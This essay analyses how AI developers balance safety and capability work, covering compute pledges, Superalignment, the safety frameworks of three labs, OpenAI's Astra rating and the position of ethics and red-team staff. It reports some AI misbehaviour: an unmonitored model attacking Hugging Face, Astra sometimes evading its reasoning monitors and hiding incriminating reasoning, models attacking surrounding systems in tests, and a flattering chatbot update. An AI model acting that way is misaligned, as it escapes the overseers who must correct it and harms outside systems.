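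Around October 1, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. It did not link the firings to the attack or to METR. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, and he described that communication as his job. The third employee, Jasmine Wang, was accused of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and she had asked for it to be removed.

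Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes a letter in which the three denied wrongdoing and warned that the firings were making colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the embedded assessors it announced in November. It is harder to tell whether employees have become less willing to report problems. If they have, the company may not notice a safety shortfall until the next incident.

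It is too early to say whether OpenAI's attention to safety will last longer than it did in 2025. That year, "Code Orange" came less than six months after OpenAI withdrew the flattering update. By early December 2026, only four and a half months had passed since OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack.

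## Spare resources and promises of computing power for safety

When OpenAI moved staff to safety work after the Hugging Face attack, it had to delay other research. A company with spare people and chips can put off choosing between the two.

Cyert and March called spare resources "organizational slack." Their examples included wages higher than workers required and prices lower than customers would have paid. At an AI developer, the most important form of slack is probably computing power beyond what it needs to serve users and train the next model.

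### How slack keeps the peace

Spare resources can help a single project meet more demands, as well as letting a company fund competing projects, according to *Content and process*. For example, if a training run has spare chips, safety staff can add tests without anyone having to give up an experiment.

Many economists regard slack as waste, and a capability researcher might say the same of chips set aside for safety. The behavioral theory also does not explain when a company will use slack to reduce conflict and when it will spend it on innovation. A rich developer can fund safety research with less internal conflict, but it may prefer to fund more ambitious models.

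Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power. Its leaders use 80 to match the best rival model and let safety researchers use the other 20. The rival then releases a better model that takes 95 units to match, which leaves five for safety researchers.

The capability group needed 19% more computing power, and the safety group's supply fell by 75% because safety gets whatever is left over. Capability researchers asked for what their target required. The managers who allocate chips met that request first, as they always had, so safety research lost computing power without anyone deciding to cut it or break a promise.

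Buying more chips might not give safety more computing power. If the developer doubled its computing power to 200 units but now needed 195 to keep up with rivals, safety would still get five units, and its share would fall to 2.5%. Since companies adjust their aspiration levels to their rivals' results, slack can disappear even at a company that is growing quickly.

The developer could instead reserve 20 units for safety before allocating the rest.

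| Situation | Capability work | Safety research | Capability shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's release | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Afterward, safety gets the remainder | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Afterward, safety has a reserved share | 80 | 20 | 15 |

A reserved share creates no extra computing power, so the shortage moves to the capability group, which then has to ask for a lower target, a later release, more chips or an exception to the rule. Leaders may well grant the exception, but staff can then see who made the decision and object to it. However, safety researchers may have no good use for 20 units in a particular month, and managers could fill the quota by relabeling other work as safety.

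### Why companies pay in promises

Reserving a share of computing power for safety can be a side payment for safety researchers' cooperation. Cyert and March thought that side payments "represent the central process of goal specification". A developer that promises its safety researchers a fifth of its chips has partly changed what the company will work on, whereas a bonus would leave its goals the same.

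Promises of computing power for safety research are hard to enforce. Gibbons points out that the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing a coalition's gains among its members, assumes that the members can make contracts about decisions. Groups inside a company often cannot make such contracts. Safety researchers have no practical way to sue for the computing power they were promised, so the promise lasts mainly as long as leaders want the researchers' cooperation or fear the embarrassment of breaking it.

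### What OpenAI promised in 2023

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.)

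The phrase "secured to date" suggests a fixed amount, based on what OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's computing power quadrupled, that amount would fall from 20% of the total to 5%. OpenAI also did not define "secured", which could include chips it had ordered but not yet received. The Decoder, a technology news site, took the promise to mean a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had at the time. The South China Morning Post wrote of power "secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases.

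It was also unclear who would receive the computing power. In his essay *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib took the promise to be for the Superalignment team (Salib, 2024). But OpenAI had promised the computing power for work on the alignment problem. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute.

Even the team did not know how OpenAI would spread the computing power over the four years. A person familiar with the team's work described several possibilities in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The table shows what each would mean if the computing power secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year.

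| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% at first, the rest at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

Under the most generous interpretation, safety would receive four times as much computing power as under the others. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could provide almost none for three years and still keep its promise.

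### The refused requests

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. Its computing power came from OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. OpenAI had announced something like a reserved share, but the team still had to compete for chips.

Researchers could also ask for "flex" computing power between budget meetings. Kahn's sources said leaders routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

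OpenAI's executives repeatedly refused the team's requests, whereas in the example of the 100 units, safety lost its chips without anyone refusing a request. Each refusal concerned only one request, so the executives may never have decided to abandon the pledge. Kahn's sources did not report how much computing power other groups needed, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was short of chips or preferred other uses for them.

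Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and staff forced his return. Sutskever had voted for the firing. He later said he regretted it, but he lost his board seat and never returned to work. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over chips. That fits Cyert and March's view of a company as a coalition, in which a group's share depends on how much others need its members. But one source said the shortages had existed from the beginning, in which case Sutskever's absence can explain only part of them.

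All of these people were anonymous. Some feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and people close to a disappointed team may have judged its treatment harshly. None said exactly how much the team received. If their account is right, OpenAI broke the promise as most readers would have understood it. A breach is harder to show under the most lenient reading, in which the company has until July 2027 and can count work by other teams.

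### Leike's resignation and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. On May 17 Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. He added that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

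Altman first conceded, "he's right we have a lot more to do," in a post that the news outlet The Blaze reproduced. He and Greg Brockman then published a longer reply calling for rigorous testing, "world-class security" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They emphasized testing models under development much more than finding theoretical ways to control future ones. They did not explain what had happened to the 20%, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

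The reply suggests another reason for the refusals: OpenAI's leaders may have come to doubt that Superalignment's research was the best use of chips. Safety tests of current models also help a company release them, so this work conflicts less with the product group's goals. But if the leaders had changed their minds, they could have announced a new pledge and explained why they were dropping the old one.

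Salib saw only two plausible explanations for the wider run of safety departures, including those of board members. Either OpenAI had abandoned safety for profit, or it had never meant its warnings about AI. He rejected the idea that the team had become obsolete, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable. He overlooked that leaders may have meant the pledge when they made it but never gave anyone the job of carrying it out. The lack of an agreed way to calculate the 20% is evidence for this, though a company that wanted to be able to break its promise would also have reason to leave it vague.

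Staff numbers also fell. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the long-term safety of highly capable AI and that about 16 remained by August 2024. His estimate excludes staff who worked on the safety of existing products, and some former Superalignment members continued similar research on other teams. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record.

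### Safety's share of computing power in 2026

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development driven by AI itself used about 12%.

The 6% figure does not show that Anthropic does less than OpenAI promised in 2023. It covers a single week, Anthropic decided what counted as safety work, and the total presumably excludes chips that serve customers. If research and development used half of the company's computing power, safety's share of the whole would be 3%. But developers have far more computing power than in 2023, so a small percentage now could exceed a fifth of what OpenAI had then. The figure is also an estimate of what safety researchers had already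 used, and does not commit Anthropic to giving them any computing power in later weeks.

OpenAI's monitoring rule of August 2026 protects computing power for safety by tying it to training. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power for the training it covers, so it uses about 17% of the total. If a rival's progress leads OpenAI to do more of this training, monitoring gets more computing power too, whereas the amount for safety would have fallen in the earlier example of the 100 units. The rule covers monitoring of current models but provides nothing for open-ended research like Superalignment's.

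### Should safety teams ask for chips or for delays?

Commenters on an online forum about AI safety have disagreed over what safety teams should bargain for. One argued that they should mostly ask for computing power and staff, because capability researchers care more about time. These researchers hate safety reviews that postpone a release, but object much less to losing 5% of their chips, and less still to a separate safety team that stays out of their way. Safety researchers value those resources highly, so both groups gain from the trade. The company may also get good publicity.

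Suppose a project takes 100 days. For 60 of them, staff are waiting for steps that extra chips would not speed up. The other 40 are computing time, which lengthens as chips become scarcer. If safety takes 5% of the chips, the project takes 60 + 40/0.95, or about 102 days, a much shorter delay for the capability group than a one-week review. If safety takes 20%, the project takes 60 + 40/0.8 = 110 days, a longer delay than the review. The capability group can therefore easily give up a small share of its chips, but a share the size of OpenAI's pledge can delay a release by itself.

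Another commenter objected that if safety staff never slow a release, the company gets good publicity while giving up little and otherwise carries on as before. A company might also dissolve a safety team once its demands became large enough to affect the schedule, and the commenter cited Superalignment as an example. In Cyert and March's terms, the chips would be a side payment for the safety staff's consent.

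The first commenter replied that a trade can benefit both sides without changing any release date, provided the safety research is good. The commenter blamed Superalignment's fate on the fight over Altman's firing, and thought that OpenAI lost more goodwill by breaking the promise than it had gained by making it, so it would have done better to promise less or nothing.

The objection is strongest when the problem is in a model about to be released. More chips for long-term research would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but a few days' delay and a simple test might have. Delaying launches would have done little for the Superalignment team, whose experiments needed chips. Safety staff who accept computing power in exchange for never delaying a launch may produce better methods for later models, but they give up their main way to correct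 the current one.

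## Written safety frameworks as settlements between groups

If safety staff had to argue for a delay before every release, they would probably lose often, because the drawbacks of waiting are obvious and the benefits are uncertain. A written safety framework settles some of these arguments in advance. The company decides which capabilities are dangerous, and what it must do about them, before anyone knows which model the rules will delay.

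### A routine as a truce

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described a company's routines as a truce between people whose interests conflict. A factory supervisor and a machine operator may disagree about how hard the operator should work, but each knows roughly what the other will tolerate, so production continues. Nelson and Winter thought that nobody could write out the terms of such a truce in full, and that people avoid changing even a poor routine because any change might restart the conflict.

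Cyert and March explained how a company can act while its goals conflict. The idea of a truce between groups helps explain why this arrangement lasts and why people inside a company may defend wording that looks inadequate to outsiders.

An AI developer's groups could accept the same framework for different reasons. Safety staff get a rule to cite when they want a delay, capability researchers know they can work freely below a threshold, and policy staff have something to show governments. But Nelson and Winter used the idea of a truce to describe what people do every day, and a framework is only a text. If staff ignore it, the result is decoupling between the text and the company's practice rather than a truce.

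Vague wording can make agreement possible. Suppose a proposed rule would block a release if too many attempted attacks succeed. Safety staff will accept no limit above 5%, and product staff will accept none below 15%. No number satisfies both groups, but both can sign a rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, to use OpenAI's phrase. If attacks on the next model succeed 2% or 30% of the time, both groups agree on whether to release it. They disagree only if the result falls between 5% and 15%, which may never happen. If it does, whoever judges what is sufficient makes the decision.

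### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still current in early December. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research group, published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
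| Trigger | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Four thresholds covering weapons, sabotage by AI and automated research | "Critical capability levels", with earlier alerts |
| Required action | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Company plans and regular Risk Reports | Security measures, and a safety case before release |
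| Who judges | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
| Room for exceptions | Judgment of what is "sufficient" | Company can change its goals if it reports this | Mitigations are partly recommendations |
| Competitors | Can justify weaker safeguards | Can oblige Anthropic to delay | Can affect whether Google follows the protocols |

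OpenAI's thresholds concern severe harm, which the company defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has High capability if it makes existing routes to such harm much easier, and Critical capability if it opens a new route. Test scores inform the rating, but the final decision also depends on "holistic judgment".

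Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more exact. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also treats the threshold as met if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If developers normally multiply their effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the pace would mean multiplying it by 81.

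The frameworks differ more in the actions they prescribe than in what triggers those actions. When a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's policy has two columns. One lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as logging all important AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious activity in the logs. The other lists stricter measures that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to take alone. Under these measures, a developer of highly automated AI research would need a strong argument that no malicious insider, not even the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe.

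OpenAI's clause on competitors allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. It must confirm this rigorously, announce the change, keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. By contrast, Anthropic's clause requires the company to delay as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay lasts until the company has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

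If a rival is careless, OpenAI's product staff can therefore argue for going faster, while Anthropic's safety staff can argue for going slower when their company has a long lead. But a clause like Anthropic's, which depends on having the lead, would not slow either of two developers who are level. Anthropic has also made commitments that apply when it can be confident that other developers are meeting its recommendations, though that confidence may be hard to get.

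The best evidence for reading safety frameworks as settlements is a passage in Anthropic's policy about its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic says that work toward these goals sometimes requires sacrifices from several groups and may conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It expects that publishing the goals will force progress on work that would otherwise be hard to prioritize. But the goals are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", so the policy puts pressure on the other groups without guaranteeing safety staff their cooperation.

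### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI (2023) called its first framework a "living document". Under that version, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical for risk in several fields, including persuasion. It could release a model only if the model scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. OpenAI (2025) announced in February that it was preparing a revision based on tests, expert feedback and new research.

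Some of the changes corrected technical mistakes. Staff had previously judged safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. OpenAI now called this approach flawed, rightly, because a model that refuses a test question may still answer someone who knows a jailbreak. The new version assesses each safeguard separately. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this as a stronger standard for sufficiently minimizing risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) liked the direction of the misuse safeguards but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Both could be right, because the new method measures the right thing but doesn't specify what result is good enough.

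OpenAI gave a different kind of reason for relying more on automated tests, saying its testing had to keep up with more frequent releases of better models. The Decoder linked the revision to shorter safety reviews. Automated tests can be as accurate as slower ones, and OpenAI kept the option of "deep dives" by human experts. But here the release schedule shaped the safety tests, as one would expect if product and safety staff had compromised.

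The removal of persuasion drew the most criticism. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI had decided to track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. It concluded that persuasion did not qualify and that many of the remedies had to come from society as a whole.

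In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that society had to respond to many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI. He pointed out that the old Critical threshold described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief they would normally resist. Such a model would be dangerous whatever society did. Even if no model was close to this level, the framework exists to prepare for capabilities that models do not yet have.

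Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Both companies had access to much the same public research, so knowledge of the risk alone does not explain their opposite decisions. They may have weighed the evidence differently, or the staff who cared about the risk may have had more influence at one company than at the other.

OpenAI also made self-improvement a separate category, which gave that risk more attention. It relied less on safety drills and more on continuous testing. Under its rules, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the company's leaders decide. The published text does not record who argued for which clause, so it cannot show that product staff won the argument over persuasion.

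### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic made a much stronger promise in its original 2023 policy. According to GovAI, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Each level had a corresponding set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this structure on February 24, 2026. Its main changes survive in the current text:

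| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Pause, whatever competitors do | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Standard for safeguards | AI Safety Levels | A "strong argument", recommended to the industry |
| Company's own plans | Safeguards for each level | Public goals that the company can revise |
| Risk assessment | Tied to capability levels | Risk Reports every three to six months |

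In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from more than two years of using it. In the policy itself, Anthropic argued more specifically that total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

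That last admission strengthens the case against the revision. Anthropic gave up its promise because of a problem it expected, before anyone had seen what a real pause would do. A promise to stop regardless of competitors matters most when competitors are not stopping, and the revision removed it in those cases. A pause by a leading developer might also have persuaded governments or rivals to act.

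Anthropic's argument is still serious, because a pause could increase the risk to the public if it simply gave the company's customers to a competitor with worse safeguards. The dispute is about how rivals and governments would react, which safety tests on Anthropic's own models cannot measure. Every group at Anthropic also has some reason to accept the company's answer. Product staff keep releasing models, and safety researchers keep access to the most advanced ones.

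The old promise to pause would have required one side to lose outright in a crisis. Version 3 has more procedures that both sides can accept. For example, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve the Risk Report if the company decides to go ahead mainly because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The policy does not record who favored or opposed dropping the pause.

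Not every later change loosened the policy. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI's halt clause had its first real test in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements.

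This is separate from the two-week pause in training after the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, and from the longer hold on OpenAI's largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused work that did not meet the new requirements |
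| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Confirmed the Critical rating |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI paused a large run and rated a model Critical, but the confirmed rating did not cause the pause. OpenAI had resumed the run four days before it announced the rating. OpenAI said the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra.

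Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on what "specified" means. The framework required the company to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but it continued smaller-scale work throughout. OpenAI could argue that it specified the safeguards in August, when it introduced isolated test environments, stricter access controls and wider monitoring. Any work that met those requirements could then continue.

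A stricter reader would expect the standard to appear in the framework. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Instead, in August 2026, when Astra was close to release, it announced that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, shows that the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. An expectation is weaker than a promise, so this was not clearly a breach. But OpenAI wrote the standard for its first Critical model while preparing to release that model, when a delay was already costly.

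OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient. In one set of tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tasks where a model could attack surrounding systems instead of doing its work, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

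These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not publish a minimum acceptable refusal rate. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defenses, including restrictions on high-risk accounts and software that checks conversations. The calculation shows only that groups can disagree about whether the same figure is reassuring or worrying.

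Other results were less favorable. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors inspect. Astra also sometimes evaded those monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI judged Astra safe enough to release partly because it was less likely to break rules.

The release was a compromise. OpenAI gave only a limited group of testers access to Astra's full hacking ability, as Fried reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026). Product staff got a broad launch within a month of the first warning, and security staff kept the most dangerous functions restricted. It is unclear whether the groups bargained over this, but both could have accepted the outcome.

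### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

Anthropic activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy in November 2026 while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticized the company for racing toward AI that can build itself.

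On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay, he argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on developers' choices, and describes voluntary steps Anthropic has taken (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

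It is unclear whether the policy required this pause. The clause about having a lead could have applied, but Anthropic also wrote in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the text did not cover. The company paused nine months after dropping its promise to pause regardless of competitors, which counts against the view that it revised the policy simply to avoid ever stopping. But a voluntary pause can end whenever the company chooses, and this one was only days old in early December. A pause in general release also affects product staff more than researchers, who may be able to keep training models and using them internally.

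### Late and missing safety reports

Developers have stretched their reporting promises more openly than their promises to stop. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, as an "experimental" version. About three weeks later, it published a short report on the model that included some safety information. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international commitment to be open about its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

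In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report it usually publishes with a major model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The revised Preparedness Framework, published the next day, covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release. The framework gives two examples but does not define the term.

In both cases, the company's defense depended largely on one word. If a release counts as "experimental" or a model does not count as "frontier", product staff can launch on time and the people who write the reports can finish later or not at all. Groups reasonably pursuing their own goals could produce this result without anyone wanting to hide anything, because a launch has a fixed date and the report often does not. OpenAI's framework provides for publishing test results for "major deployments" but sets no deadline.

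Anthropic has reduced this conflict by separating most of its risk reporting from its launches. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also analyze any public model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, and it must analyze an internal model within 30 days of finding that the model poses significantly greater risks than those already covered. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps to these intervals, although an internal model may be in use for weeks before they learn about it.

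OpenAI published Astra's safety overview on the day of release. It then kept changing the accompanying system card, recording updates to some of the alignment tests on September 22 (OpenAI, 2026) and adding an appendix a week later about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The framework requires a new assessment of an agent only if it substantially extends what AI can do, and OpenAI described dots as using existing capabilities. The decision was OpenAI's to make, though some may think that a model working continuously deserves a separate report.

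### Learning or bargaining?

The companies say they made most revisions because they had learned more about the risks. This is plausible, since they wrote their first frameworks in 2023, when no model was close to the most serious thresholds. A company that never revised a document that old would be neglecting safety.

The changes of August 2026 are the best example of learning, because OpenAI filled a gap that an accident had exposed. After a model that nobody was monitoring attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," as Constantin recounts. OpenAI then imposed expensive controls on its researchers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes protections that begin during research, whereas the company's 2025 framework concentrated on release.

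Learning and bargaining should affect particular clauses differently:

| Clause | Sign of learning | Sign of bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | New evidence moves some thresholds down and others up | Thresholds rise as models approach them |
| Test method | The new test predicts real harm better | The new test is faster, with no evidence on accuracy |
| Competitors | Evidence about how rivals respond to restraint | The clause appears without such evidence |
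| Safety goals | The company keeps goals it has missed and reports the failure | Goals become easier after the company misses them |

By these standards, OpenAI's new way of judging safeguards looks like learning, and its greater use of automated tests is at least partly an accommodation to the release schedule. Dropping persuasion could be either. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause more because of a forecast about competitors than because of anything it discovered about its models. The forecast may still be right, but safety research alone cannot have produced the change.

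Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, but the timing of such changes does little to show why a developer made them. Developers learn most about a capability when their models nearly have it, which is also when a strict threshold starts to cost them money. A developer would therefore revise a threshold at the same time whether it was responding to new knowledge or to financial pressure.

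Both can also happen at once, because groups use new evidence to argue for what they already want. Safety staff might cite a failed test as a reason for stricter rules, while product staff cite a year without accidents as one for looser rules. Drafts and internal comments would show which evidence changed people's minds, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes them with its framework.

Anthropic's roadmap may provide a clearer test. The company has said it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it, and it keeps its old goals online. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that it met one goal on October 6, almost three months early, by developing an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as outside participants in its reward program. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of meeting this goal, so it was not trivial. But meeting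 a goal early does little to test a settlement between internal groups, and a better test would be a goal that Anthropic could meet only by postponing a valuable product.

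## How safety staff press their case, and what follows when they lose

A written framework covers only the risks its writers foresaw. Safety staff who worry about other risks, or who think the company is bending its own rules, have to persuade colleagues with different goals.

*Organizations*, by March and Simon, describes four ways of handling such a conflict. In problem solving, groups assume they share a goal and search for an option that serves it. In persuasion, they disagree about immediate goals, but one side tries to show that the other's position conflicts with a deeper goal they share. In bargaining, they accept that their goals differ and exchange offers or threats. Politics is bargaining in which a group also tries to change who takes part, for example by bringing in the board, other employees or the government.

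Suppose a safety researcher wants to delay a flattering chatbot by a week:

| Response | What the researcher might do |
|---|---|
| Problem solving | Write a flattery test that takes one day, so that the launch date barely moves |
| Persuasion | Show product staff that flattered users eventually lose trust and cancel |
| Bargaining | Accept the launch date in return for more chips, or refuse to sign the safety report |
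| Politics | Take the concern to the board or a newspaper |

March and Simon expected managers to treat most conflicts as matters for problem solving or persuasion, even when the groups wanted different things. By bargaining openly, managers would admit that the company has no single goal, and a manager who lost would look weak.

A researcher who loses the argument can keep trying or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice is any attempt to change a bad situation instead of escaping it. Hirschman thought that voice is much more effective when exit is possible, because managers have less reason to listen to people who will never leave.

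OpenAI's staff made the most effective threat to leave in November 2023, though not on behalf of safety. After the board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Some staff, including Greg Brockman, had already left, according to Fortune (2023). The threat was believable because Microsoft had jobs waiting and OpenAI could not have run without its staff. Altman returned within days. A safety team is much smaller, and a developer could keep selling its products for some time without one.

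### Persuading one product team at a time

Ethics staff at large technology companies have had to rely mostly on persuasion. Sanna Ali and three coauthors interviewed 25 people in the industry, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. Their employers had between 6,000 and several hundred thousand staff. According to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), Ali expected to find that product teams' work was decoupled from their leaders' principles. The interviews largely supported her. Ethics staff had to sell their services to one product team after another, with mixed success.

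Some product teams refused to work with ethics staff, who had no authority to insist. Other teams invited them so close to a launch that they could get only a few of the necessary fixes made. Product staff sometimes thought that fairness would conflict with goals such as user engagement. When ethics staff asked for a delay, the manager in charge could say no. Ali blamed incentives that favored launching immediately, and product managers later made the same complaint to Smith and colleagues.

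Reorganizations undid some of what persuasion had achieved. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports Ali's finding that when companies reshuffled their teams, ethics staff lost key relationships and the companies lost institutional memory of earlier decisions. Ethics staff also struggled to quantify their concerns in companies that ran on metrics. Raising a concern became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalized backgrounds.

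The most successful approach Ali found relied on a requirement rather than persuasion. Some companies made product teams complete an impact assessment early in development, which ethics staff then reviewed. If a product was meant for a sensitive use, such as bail or sentencing, the two groups worked out together whether it might treat some people unfairly. If it might, ethics staff stayed involved until the end. Ali favored this arrangement but warned that product teams could tick the boxes that suited them and avoid the harder questions.

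Ren and colleagues mention a less ambitious tactic from other research: adding fairness questions to a review that products already have to pass, such as a privacy assessment. Staff then do not have to argue that a review should happen.

Both tactics seem sensible, but the evidence for them comes from what staff told interviewers, and nobody compared the resulting products with others. Ali also published her study in June 2023, before most companies had reorganized around chatbots, and her interviewees worked at companies much larger than OpenAI or Anthropic were then.

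Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI (tested it by trying to make it fail) or did closely related work. Five were university researchers, and more than half of the testers had less than a year's experience. Red teaming often happened after developers had finished a product and just before its release, which left little chance to change the design. Delays are also most disruptive at that stage, so it was a bad time for testers to make their case.

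Companies also limited what testers could look for. One tester, at a large social media platform, belonged to a team of four that monitored lists of keywords. He said the team never discussed anything beyond the assigned words. Another worked for an outside firm that companies hired to test their systems. His team got a model to invent news of a weather disaster, and the leaders at first thought the result might be useful for promotion on social media. Later they angrily ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said, meaning the staff who defend the system.

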